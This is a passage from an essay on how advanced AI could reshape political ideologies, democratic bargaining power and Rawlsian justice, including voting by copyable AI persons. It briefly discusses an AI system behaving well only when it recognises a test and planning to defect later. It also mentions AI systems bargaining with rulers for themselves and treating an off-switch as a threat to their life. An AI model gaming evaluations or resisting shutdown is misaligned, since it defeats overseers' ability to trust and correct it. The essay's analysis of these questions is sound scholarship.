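| *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Market rewards, no basic income | Firms, within liberal democracies | Humans | Liberalism rebuilt around the same core |
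| Defensive accelerationism | Public money for defensive technology | Many small centres of power | Humans | New policy inside existing traditions |
| Plurality | Public money follows breadth of support | Overlapping communities | Members of many groups at once | Liberalism rebuilt around the same core |
| Viatopia | Abundance, with shares left open | Collective deliberation | Left open | Thin ideology at most |

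None of these is a full ideology with a new core. Most of their supporters would have to borrow a position on health care or pensions, usually from liberals or libertarians. Viatopia is still more a political philosophy than an ideology, because no significant group is competing for power in its name. That could change, since socialists were also few in 1827 and their early schemes were no more complete.

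The newest ideas are about who can be a member of the political community. Most liberals and socialists have assumed that citizens are human, but effective accelerationists and some up-wingers do not. If any of these doctrines develops into a fuller one, it will probably start with the question of membership.

### Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's "vector field"

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take a position between keeping the old doctrines as they are and inventing new ones. Without choosing a political philosophy themselves, they ask how superintelligence should change the policies of people who already have one. On their view, someone who gives an objective such as economic equality an emphasis *X* today should give it a different emphasis, *f*(*X*), in the special circumstances *Y* of superintelligence. The paper tries to draw a *vector field*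 for politics, meaning a map that shows the direction of change from each starting position.

In their simplest example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger if a superintelligence went wrong, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to share the benefits if it goes well. They also argue that people with very different politics have a reason to agree in advance to spread wealth and power widely. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

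The strongest argument is about abundance. If the economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, or about six doublings, 5 per cent of world output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, by the paper's calculation. Someone who thinks a basic income is too expensive today might then support it without caring more about equality. A very rich state could end poverty elsewhere by giving away only 0.1 per cent of its income, so whether it gave anything would matter far more than whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent. On this argument, enough growth would make some political conflicts much easier to settle, whereas Harari thought growth could no longer settle them.

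This is close to a method for absorbing AI into existing traditions, since each tradition keeps its values and changes its policies. The paper is less neutral elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues want societies to be ready for drastic measures if global cooperation fails disastrously, possibly including worldwide surveillance or a single world authority. Many liberals would rather accept some risk. The paper also favours continuity in who holds wealth and power, but only for people who dislike upheaval, which a revolutionary socialist might welcome. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the method works only if different ideologies are pushed in similar directions. The objective must also still make sense. A socialist whose core includes labour would have trouble applying *f* in a world without work.

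### Who gains from a new order

Some critics distrust the search for new doctrines. The Irish academic James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of an unavoidable new order serves the companies building AI. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, voters can only adapt to it, and its builders seem like the natural people to plan for it. De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal likewise argue in *The Ideologies Behind AI* that AI is an ideological project rather than an inevitable force.

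Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, adds that Renaissance alchemists also promised endless wealth and life, and that Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on them. The comparison works well for immortality, which nobody is close to delivering, but badly for AI in general. Alchemists never made gold, while AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

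A claim can be true even if someone benefits from people believing it. Mill owners gained from the belief that nobody could stop machinery, and machinery did spread. Their interest was still a reason to check the claim, and the same applies to Andreessen, whose firm profits if governments leave AI alone. But people without such an interest, including Harari, also expect AI to transform society. In the London conversation that The Nerve published, Harari called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious" and argued against it.

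The critics are more convincing about inevitability. AI may well change society as much as industry did, but that would not mean nobody can influence how fast this happens or who benefits. Parliament could not reverse the invention of the spinning machine, but it barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Suspicion about motives also applies to the opposite view, since a company that wants to avoid new rules has good reason to say the existing ones are enough.

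## The argument that democracy depends on people being needed

Even if none of these doctrines attracts many followers, AI could still transform politics by changing who has power. Several writers argue that ordinary people won votes, schools and pensions largely because rulers could not manage without them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they feared revolt.
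2. They therefore gave ordinary people political rights and a share of the wealth.
3. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the army, and it could make revolt hopeless.
4. Rulers would then have little reason to keep the concessions.

The argument involves rulers both needing people and fearing them, and AI might remove one without the other. People could still revolt if robots did all the work but none of the fighting, and they could still strike if the army were automated but the economy relied on human workers.

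History only partly supports the first two steps. Stalin needed Soviet workers and soldiers but never let them vote him out, so being needed does not guarantee democracy. Retired people do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes give some protection even to people the state does not need. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers, who would also lose if a government abolished elections. No country has yet tested how well votes protect people when the state needs hardly anyone.

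### From Harari to *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argues that liberal democracy succeeded in the twentieth century because of technological conditions that may not last. Workers were vital to the economy and could turn that into political power. He contrasts the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, whose supporters mattered to the economy but had no political power, with the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump, many of whose supporters still had political power but feared losing their economic value. He thinks losing economic value is harder to fight than exploitation, because an elite that exploits people still needs them. He also notes that dictators used to make bad decisions because nobody could process all the information they collected. He suggests that AI might remove this handicap, and that elections might then continue as a "facade".

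In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a darker outcome, which he presents as a worst case, not a forecast. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but depended on them for food, and they also relied on stewards, clerks and blacksmiths. The owners of advanced AI and robots might be the first elite that doesn't need other people.

The owners might not even need markets. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and household help, and the government collects tax at nearly every step. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and cleaned its house, few transactions would be left to tax. Governments could still tax the land and the robots, so finding something to tax looks solvable. The harder problem is the political one of making the owners pay.

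Harari and Carvalho both imagine a human elite that gains from AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. In their view, people keep institutions serving human interests explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, cultures and states cannot run without human work and cooperation. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and some of them may refuse an order. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

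Competition would then erode both kinds. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept humans as its generals and officials might fall behind its rivals. Each step would seem sensible to the people taking it. In the milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, people might be richer than ever but have little influence over events. In *absolute disempowerment*, they could not afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would outbid them.

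*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped with automation half-finished, people would keep plenty of leverage, since even twenty crane operators can close a port if no machine can do their job.

### The vote as a believable promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) turns the historical half of the argument into a mathematical model. The model is meant to explain why a rich elite would give votes to poor people who will use them to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite had a *commitment problem*, meaning that it could not make its promises believable because it would later gain by breaking them.

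Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, of which the poor majority get 30 and the elite 70. If the poor revolt, they take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys 40 per cent of the economy, leaving them with 60 a year and the elite with nothing. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but about one year in four, a slump or a lost war gives them the chance.

When that happens, the elite can offer them money. Say the highest tax that the elite could collect would raise the income of the poor to 70. That beats 60, but the elite will stop paying as soon as the danger passes, and the poor know it. They can expect 70 in one year out of four and 30 in the others:

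(¼ × 70) + (¾ × 30) = 40

This is less than 60, so they revolt. If they have the vote, however, they can set the tax themselves and get 70 every year. The elite keep 30, which is better than nothing. Both sides therefore prefer democracy to revolution. (The numbers are invented, and unlike the model they ignore the fact that people prefer income sooner rather than later.)

Oddly, the model implies that the poor are less likely to win the vote if they can revolt often. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, temporary payments would bring them an average of 66, and they would accept the money without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a real democracy. As evidence from Britain, they cite the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that his reform was meant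 "to prevent the necessity of revolution". They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to extend the vote, especially to women. To the extent that values mattered, the vote may be safer than the model implies.

In the original model a revolt always succeeds, so the model needs a small change to cover AI. Suppose that surveillance and armed drones cut the chance of success to 5 per cent, and that rebels who fail lose everything. A revolt is then worth an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 a year to the poor, far less than the 30 they already have, so the elite need not offer them money or votes to prevent one. Even a mild punishment would deter them. If failure cost the poor only 2 of their 30, a revolt would bring them an average of 29.6, which is still less than they have now.

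In this model, the vote would become more necessary for keeping the peace if AI only made revolts rarer, but unnecessary if AI made them hopeless.

But this only explains why an elite would refuse to grant the vote, and most rich countries granted it long ago. The model assumes that the elite can never take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but they think it is hard to exclude people who already have votes and parties. In the example, democracy costs the elite 40 a year, so they have a strong motive to end it if they can do so easily. To show that existing democracies are in danger, the pessimists have to show that AI makes coups easier as well as revolts harder.

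### Would human work still be worth paying for?

Goldstein and Salib object to several steps of the argument. First, they doubt that human work must become worthless if AI is better at everything. They cite *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to do.

Suppose an hour of AI time can produce either $500 worth of medical research or five school lessons, while a person can teach one lesson an hour and do no research. Although the AI teaches five times faster, each lesson it gives costs $100 in lost research, so a school would pay a person up to $100 an hour to teach instead. If the AI improved and its research became ten times more valuable, each AI lesson would cost $1,000, and the human teacher's wage could rise to as much as $1,000 an hour as a result.

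This works only while AI time is scarce. If anyone could rent another hour of it for $1, an AI lesson would cost 20 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that for one. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages would fall if AI ran out of more valuable things to do. Wages would also fall if AI and people competed for the same scarce necessities, such as energy, or if AI became so much cleverer than people that explaining a task to a person was not worth the trouble. But rich customers might pay extra for human work, and any tasks that only people could do might become a larger part of the economy.

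Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. They think AI could end this because, unlike earlier machines, it would not just take over narrow tasks and leave the rest to people. In their simplified projection, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, high wages during the transition would be weak evidence about what comes next.

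Chess followed a similar path. According to Harari, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for several years after IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the people later stopped adding anything. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Most jobs, however, are not closed games with fixed rules like chess.

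People's skills could also decline. Carvalho imagines a school pupil who reads that an AI system now outperforms 85 per cent of entrants in programming contests, up from 50 per cent. The pupil has less reason to learn programming. If enough pupils decide not to learn it, the next generation will be easier to replace even if the AI has not improved.

Nobody knows how these forces will balance, but wages are a poor measure of political power. A wage depends on what one more worker adds, while bargaining power depends on what happens if all the workers stop. The teacher in the example might earn $1,000 an hour even if a teachers' strike would do little harm to the economy, because AI could take over the lessons with only a tiny cut to its research. Comparative advantage could therefore keep people prosperous even if nobody needed them.

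### Oil states and AI states

Some governments already depend little on their people. A *rentier state* lives on income from a resource such as oil, so it has less reason to care about its citizens' work and taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI will give other states the same incentives. Governments now build schools partly because educated people pay more tax, and technology companies do their programmers' laundry because good programmers are hard to find. AI resembles oil more than the steam engine because it takes enormous capital to build, a few organisations control it, and it can bring in money without many workers. Unlike oil, it doesn't run out, so a government would not have to prepare for needing its people again.

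Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs will always go to people. Most parents would want a human teacher for their children, but they argue that somebody must also have a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

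Oil wealth does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but it also implies that autocrats would have less reason to share if AI removed the threat.

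Norway is more encouraging. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already quite democratic did not. Many rich countries will likewise have their institutions in place before transformative AI arrives. However, Norway still needed people to run its army, police and courts, and most of its economy, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs people for these things.

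Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states fails altogether. They rely on the definition of a rentier state given by Hazem Beblawi, an economist who helped develop the theory in the 1980s. By his definition, most of the income must come from abroad, and only a few people can be involved in producing it. The typical case is a Gulf state that owns its oil and can collect the money without taxing anyone. AI profits, by contrast, would come largely from private companies at home.

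They are right about the definition, but it may not matter much. A country whose AI companies sold mainly to foreigners could meet both of Beblawi's conditions. And Drago and Laine worry about a government that does not need most of its people, which is possible wherever the customers live.

### Taxing the owners of AI

Goldstein and Salib also reply that if citizens own the AI, the state still depends on them for taxes. Owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, just as workers can strike today. Voters would also demand redistribution, because almost everyone would need it. People could use that money to buy shares in AI, which would spread ownership further. Citizens would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want.

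Kulveit and colleagues considered redistribution, and they think it moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on payments from a government that no longer needs them. Their purchasing power would last only as long as politicians had a reason to maintain it.

Broad ownership is also different from broad control. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51 per cent of a company, which buys 51 per cent of ten smaller companies, each of which does the same. The investor can control companies worth $300 billion while being entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. Millions of small shareholders might own the rest and have no power to switch off any of the companies' machines.

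Owners of AI may also have less leverage than strikers. A government cannot easily do a striking miner's job, but it can send troops to a data centre and keep the machines running. Goldstein and Salib rely on something similar elsewhere in their reply, where they say that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. That seems plausible in a working democracy, but a government that can seize the AI for its voters can also keep it for itself. It would then own its source of income, as a Gulf state owns oil. Expropriation would help people only if they could still control the government.

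### Elections and automated repression

Goldstein and Salib look to *selectorate theory* for that control. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out the theory in 2003. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. Leaders want to stay in office, so they spend money on whatever buys that support most cheaply.

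Suppose the leader of a country with 1,000 voters has $1 million to spend. She can build a hospital worth $3,000 to each voter, or she can hand out the cash.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash per supporter | Value of the hospital to each | What she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $100,000 | $3,000 | Cash |
| 333 | $3,003 | $3,000 | Almost no difference |
| 501 | $1,996 | $3,000 | Hospital |

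A leader who needs a majority has an incentive to build a hospital that voters want, even if she cares only about her career. That incentive doesn't depend on whether the voters have jobs, so Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for it to disappear in a world of advanced AI. They seem right on this narrow point, since retired people already benefit from the incentive.

But the theory that Goldstein and Salib use to defend democracy also describes how it could fail, because it is about the people a leader needs, who may not be the people who can vote. If a president who has lost an election can stay in office with the help of ten people who control an automated army, her winning coalition is ten. That puts her in the first row of the table, however many people voted. Eibl and Hertog list Bueno de Mesquita and one of his co-authors among the scholars who expect the rulers of oil-rich states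 to neglect their people.

Leaders who lose elections usually leave because soldiers, police and officials would not obey them if they stayed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to avoid hurting the part of the population from which it recruits its forces, and that individual officers can refuse orders. Machines that obeyed whoever held the passwords would not refuse orders, and a government that used them in place of people would not have to avoid hurting the group it once recruited from.

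Some evidence suggests that AI already helps governments control unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. China has also exported the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. These systems help human police find people, and the police could still refuse to make arrests. The Chinese results are therefore reasonable evidence that AI makes revolt harder in an autocracy, but not that it can overturn an election in a democracy.

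Goldstein and Salib give two reasons rulers might still have something to fear. Technology could make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, an idea they take from Bostrom. AI systems might also have goals of their own and bargain with the rulers who rely on them.

Neither threats from individuals nor bargaining by AI systems would do much for the public. Rulers gave way to nineteenth-century crowds partly because the crowds would go home if they got what they wanted. A few individuals with engineered viruses cannot make that kind of deal on behalf of everyone else, and rulers would be more likely to respond with surveillance than with votes. Drago and Laine point out that Bostrom described a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI systems that bargained for a share of the wealth would get it for themselves,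 and people would benefit only if their interests happened to coincide with those of the AI systems.

But automation need not make coups easier. Machines could be harder to misuse than soldiers if they refused unlawful orders and if no single person could change their instructions. Parliament, the courts and regional governments could share control of them. Whether elections remain binding would then depend much more on how governments design and command these forces than on how many people have jobs. As of December 2026, no country has replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines, so these decisions are still open.

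### Old principles and new bargaining power

The argument could be right without people needing new principles. Liberals who think all adults have an equal right to choose their government do not base that right on how useful people are as workers. The argument is about why rulers listened to such claims. It weakens only defences of democracy that rest entirely on its practical advantages, such as faster growth or better armies, since AI might give dictatorships the same advantages.

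People might instead need new bargaining power, and most of the proposals for it are old. Carvalho wants competition law to return to its original purpose of limiting political as well as economic power. Defending America's first federal antitrust law in 1890, Senator John Sherman argued that a people who would not accept a king in politics should not accept one in trade. Carvalho also proposes choosing some members of parliament by lot, as the Athenians chose councils and juries, so that a rich minority could not decide who sat there. He wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI so that they keep a tax base and avoid relying on American companies.

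Drago and Laine prefer to change the incentives through technology. They would spread AI widely, build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and invest in defences against AI disasters, partly because a disaster would give governments a reason to centralise control. Goldstein and Salib's hope for broad ownership resembles Leo XIII's wish that as many workers as possible should own property. Liberals, conservatives and socialists could all adopt some of these proposals without changing their core concepts.

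Some of the proposals conflict. Carvalho most fears that an AI company will come to dominate, and more competition between AI companies would make that harder. But Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for pushing companies and governments to hand their decisions to AI. They would begin by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

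Most of the remedies are also laws, which only help while somebody can enforce them. A seat in parliament or a share certificate is worth little if the government can safely ignore it. Legal limits on who can command automated forces therefore look more urgent than any scheme for sharing income, since the income depends on those limits.

Chartists and German Social Democrats could gain leverage even through decades of defeat, because industry kept adding to the number of workers and to the damage a strike could do. If AI gradually makes people less necessary, reformers now would lose leverage with each year of delay.

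## The argument that theories of justice assume human citizens

Liberals can reply that equal rights never depended on anyone's usefulness. But David Hume and John Rawls, two leading theorists of justice, both thought that justice applies among beings who are roughly equal in power and who gain by cooperating. AI could upset these conditions by making a few people far more powerful than the rest. It could also one day add citizens who are not human. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) explores the second possibility and concludes that it "calls for a new political philosophy".

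### The circumstances of justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asked when rules about property would be useless. If nature supplied everything anyone wanted, nobody would bother to divide it up. After a shipwreck, people would grab whatever kept them afloat without asking who owned it. He also imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist them. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would not owe them justice. He added that superior strength had tempted Europeans to see Native Americans this way, and to treat them without justice or even humanity.

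Rawls adopted much of this in *A Theory of Justice*. His *circumstances of justice* are the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. People share a territory, and their abilities are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are scarce enough that people need to cooperate, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down.

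### Rawls's two moral powers

Rawls later asked, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could accept the same principles of justice. He needed a description of a citizen that a Catholic and an atheist could both accept, so he avoided claims about souls or human nature. His *political conception of the person* relies on two capacities, which he called moral powers:

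- a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them;
- a conception of the good, meaning the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

For Rawls, someone is a full and equal member of society if and only if they have both powers to a minimum degree. Without a sense of justice they would ignore other people's claims, and without a conception of the good they would have no goals to advance by cooperating. Rawls assumed that nearly all humans have both powers, but his definition doesn't require being human.

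### Could an AI system have them?

Most philosophers who write about the moral status of AI ask whether it could be *sentient*, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead ask whether an AI system with no experiences could still have Rawls's two powers. They think it could, in principle.

The first power is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them to cases, and act *from* them. Examiners can test the first two skills. The third is harder to test, because a citizen who obeys the principles only when it is advantageous is not really committed to them. But Rawls worried that such citizens would defect as soon as the balance of power shifted, which is a worry about reliability. Researchers could place a system in simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it kept to the same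 principles when they put it at a disadvantage.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a system might recognise such a test and behave better than usual. They set this problem aside because they only need testing to be possible in principle. The problem could be serious in practice, since a system that planned to defect later would have the strongest reason to pass. They also point out that nobody can fully verify human motives either, and that researchers are learning to inspect how AI models work internally.

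To have the second power, a system must have a stable account of what it values, be able to revise that account, and let it guide its actions. A sceptic might say that nothing can be good *for* a system without feelings, just as a profit is not good for the spreadsheet that calculates it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people's conceptions of the good often leave feelings out. An artist, for example, may care only about the work and not about being happy. Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare requires feelings, and Rawls's conception is supposed to avoid taking sides.

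The argument shows fairly well that Rawls's definition does not refer to sentience, even implicitly. It is less convincing about what a state should do. The artist still has feelings, whatever she thinks of them. Many reasonable citizens also believe that only a conscious being can be wronged, so a law that gave equal rights to unconscious machines would override their view, just as a ban on such rights would override the opposite view. Rawls could leave out sentience because he was writing about humans, for whom it made no difference.

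Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current AI system qualifies. Language models can explain theories of justice well enough to pass a graduate examination, but they act on them inconsistently. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that it is "presently fanciful" to think a language model could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime. They expect future systems to have both powers, though they think developers would probably have to build these in deliberately, along with lasting memory and stable commitments. In their view, such systems would not have to be cleverer than ordinary people.

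### Revise, reject, extend or rethink

If such an *artificial person* were possible, a follower of Rawls could respond in four ways.

| Response | What it involves | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revise | Add sentience to Rawls's conception | No account of sentience is acceptable to all reasonable citizens |
| Reject | Adopt a fuller theory of what a person is | Gives up the search for terms that everyone can accept |
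| Extend | Give artificial persons the same rights as humans | Ignores how differently they would live |
| Rethink | Accept them as persons and work out new terms | Nobody yet knows the terms |

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think all four may be defensible, but tentatively prefer the last. They dislike the first partly because officials would have to judge what goes on in a citizen's mind. Rawls compared people's shares of *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, not how happy those goods made them. On their reading, he thought the government should not concern itself with citizens' inner lives.

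Lazar briefly defended the second response in 2023, and others still do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that human-like rights belong only to a being with a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes both pleasure and suffering. They doubt that present neural networks are conscious, and think that swarms of AI agents, even if conscious, would have the wrong kind of consciousness for such rights. They recommend building "qualiaphobic" systems, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, building such systems would not prevent the creation of artificial persons, because an unconscious system could still have both moral powers.

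The third response would simply extend citizenship to artificial persons, as earlier reformers extended it to workers and women. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that existing principles of justice were framed for humans, who all live in roughly similar ways. An artificial person would not need health care, but it might have a comparable claim to hardware maintenance. It could also live indefinitely and restore itself from an old copy. They therefore think it would have equal standing but different claims, and they give three reasons why those claims cannot be worked out from existing theories.

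### Equal power and mutual need

The first reason is that the circumstances of justice might not hold. People are roughly equal in power partly because each has a single mortal body that can be in only one place at a time. An AI system with only human-level abilities could copy itself thousands of times and run for centuries. It would need electricity and computer chips instead of food and shelter, so it would compete with people for some resources but might not need their cooperation to get them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city because it is self-sufficient.

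Humans could then become like the weak creatures in Hume's example, with a claim only to gentle treatment. But the paper's definition of a person makes this less likely. An artificial person would have a sense of justice, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar define as a commitment that survives changes in the balance of power. A system that dropped fair terms once it could win without them would never have met the definition. The worst danger therefore comes from powerful AI systems that are *not* persons in Rawls's sense, and from people who control them.

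The problem is also older than AI. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that theories based on a contract between rough equals deal badly with people who have severe disabilities and who may not be able to offer others much in return. Most people think justice covers them anyway, so either rough equality is not a condition of justice, or existing theories needed repair long before anyone worried about AI.

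### Copies and votes

The second reason concerns democracy, where "one person, one vote" works because people are easy to count. Suppose a town with 10,000 human voters holds a referendum on a new power line for data centres. The humans vote 6,000 to 4,000 against. One artificial citizen is in favour, and on the eve of the vote it makes 2,000 copies of itself with identical memories and opinions. The proposal passes by 6,001 votes to 6,000, and the next day the copies merge back into one. If each copy costs $20 to run for a day, changing the result costs $40,000.

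The town could refuse to count new copies. But suppose another artificial citizen copied itself once, ten years ago. One version now runs a hospital, the other writes poetry, and they disagree about almost everything. The table shows how three possible rules would treat the two cases if both originals have been running for more than ten years.

| Rule | Votes for the 2,000 copies and their original | Votes for the hospital manager and the poet | Problem |
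| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per running copy | 2,001 | 2 | Anyone with money can buy an election |
| One per original system | 1 | 1 | Two different citizens share a vote |
| One per copy at least five years old | 1 | 2 | A patient buyer can make the copies early |

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. A legislature could still choose a rule, just as it sets a voting age of 18, which is also somewhat arbitrary. But a voting age affects everyone equally over a lifetime, while each of these rules either lets some citizens multiply their influence or denies a vote to someone who seems to deserve one.

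Even Goldstein and Salib agree that democracy could break if AI systems are easy to copy. They suggest several remedies, the first of which is to deny the vote to AI systems designed to do what their owners want, because these systems would only duplicate their owners' votes. This seems right on Rawls's terms too, since such a system arguably has no conception of the good of its own.

They also suggest capping the total AI vote. With a cap of 10 per cent of all votes and 10,000 humans voting, AI systems would have at most 1,111 votes, however many copies they made. The power line would lose by 6,000 to 5,111. But if the AI systems all voted the same way, they would still decide any referendum in which humans split more evenly than about 56 to 44.

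A cap also gives up equality between persons. Prussia did something similar from 1849 to 1918. It sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid and gave each class a third of the electors, regardless of its size. This protected the rich minority, and socialists attacked the system for decades. If artificial persons came to outnumber humans, they might see a cap much as the socialists saw the Prussian system.

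Another option is to limit copying, or to require that each new copy get randomly varied political opinions. Two thousand copies with random views would split about evenly, so nobody would gain by making them. The arithmetic works, but liberals would never allow a state to randomize children's opinions as this would randomize those of new citizens. Goldstein and Salib instead propose installing basic liberal values in each copy, which is closer to what schools already attempt, though presumably much more effective.

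Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that a simple majority could not change them. They compare the rules to the United States Senate, which gives small states extra weight, and to the Bill of Rights. These devices are old, which suggests that liberals could absorb AI voters without a new philosophy. Yet Goldstein and Salib say the choice between remedies depends partly on whether AI systems have a wellbeing that matters morally, and how it relates to human wellbeing. Constitutional lawyers can design a cap, but they would still need an account of what makes one fair.

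### The veil of ignorance

The third reason concerns Rawls's method for finding principles of justice. He asked what terms people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. They have to consider each position and ask whether the person in it could accept the terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could do this for an artificial person, which might have no inner life to imagine. They think an artificial person would find it easier to do this for humans, since a system trained on vast amounts of human writing might understand people quite well.

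This is probably the weakest of the three reasons. Rawls used primary goods because people want them whatever their plans are, so nobody has to feel what others feel or know the details of every life. A similar list for artificial persons might include electricity, computing time and protection against deletion or forced changes to their values.

Some items would still be hard to judge. Most humans would regard a year of unconsciousness as a serious loss, but an artificial person switched off for a year might not mind. It might not mind deletion either, if a recent copy survived. People could ask it, but its answer might depend on how a company had trained it.

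Copying is a bigger problem for a rival version of the veil. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a fair chooser should assume an equal chance of being anyone. If eight billion humans lived alongside eight trillion artificial persons, the chooser would have about a one in a thousand chance of being human, and so little reason to protect human interests. Rawls's choosers ignore such odds and protect the worst-off group, so large numbers of copies are less of a problem for his theory.

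### Cohen on facts and principles

All three reasons start from facts about humans that would not be true of artificial persons. G. A. Cohen argued in *Facts and Principles* (2003) that any principle that depends on a fact rests on a deeper principle that does not. For example, people should keep their promises because others cannot pursue their projects if nobody keeps promises. That fact supports promise-keeping only for someone who already thinks people should help one another pursue their projects. If the fact changed, the rule about promises might no longer apply, but the deeper principle would remain.

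"One person, one vote" would then be a rule for citizens who cannot copy themselves. The deeper principle might be that everyone bound by a decision should have an equal say in it, which counts against letting one citizen buy 2,000 extra votes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Cohen themselves, and they expect that people will have to return to basic convictions about fairness, equality and freedom and work out what these require in a mixed society.

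Cohen's argument doesn't guarantee that people will agree on the deeper principles, or that these will be precise enough to settle anything. For example, the principle that everyone should have an equal say doesn't determine whether the hospital manager and the poet are one citizen or two. Rawls's followers also can't simply adopt the argument, because Cohen made it against Rawls, who thought that even the first principles of justice could depend on general facts about people.

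Even so, what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call a new political philosophy looks more like the New Liberalism of 1900 than the socialism of 1827. They keep freedom and equality at the core and give a new account of what these values require. On the scale of novelty, this is a rebuilt tradition, though the rebuilding would be very large.

### Refusing to create artificial persons

Many people would rather avoid the problem. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects legal personhood for AI systems and adds that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood". It has more than 900 individual signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The groups behind it range from churches and conservative media to labour unions (Hardin, 2026).

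The second half of that clause, which matters more than the first, allows that a machine might deserve personhood and calls on developers to stop before they build one. The rest of the declaration depends on developers doing so. It calls for off-switches on powerful AI systems and a ban on systems that can copy themselves. Both are sensible rules for tools, and the ban would also prevent the voting problem, but an artificial person could reasonably see an off-switch as a threat to its life.

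Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could accept much of this. They think people must respect artificial persons once they exist, but they leave open whether anyone should create them. They object only to denying such beings personhood afterwards on the grounds that admitting them would be inconvenient.

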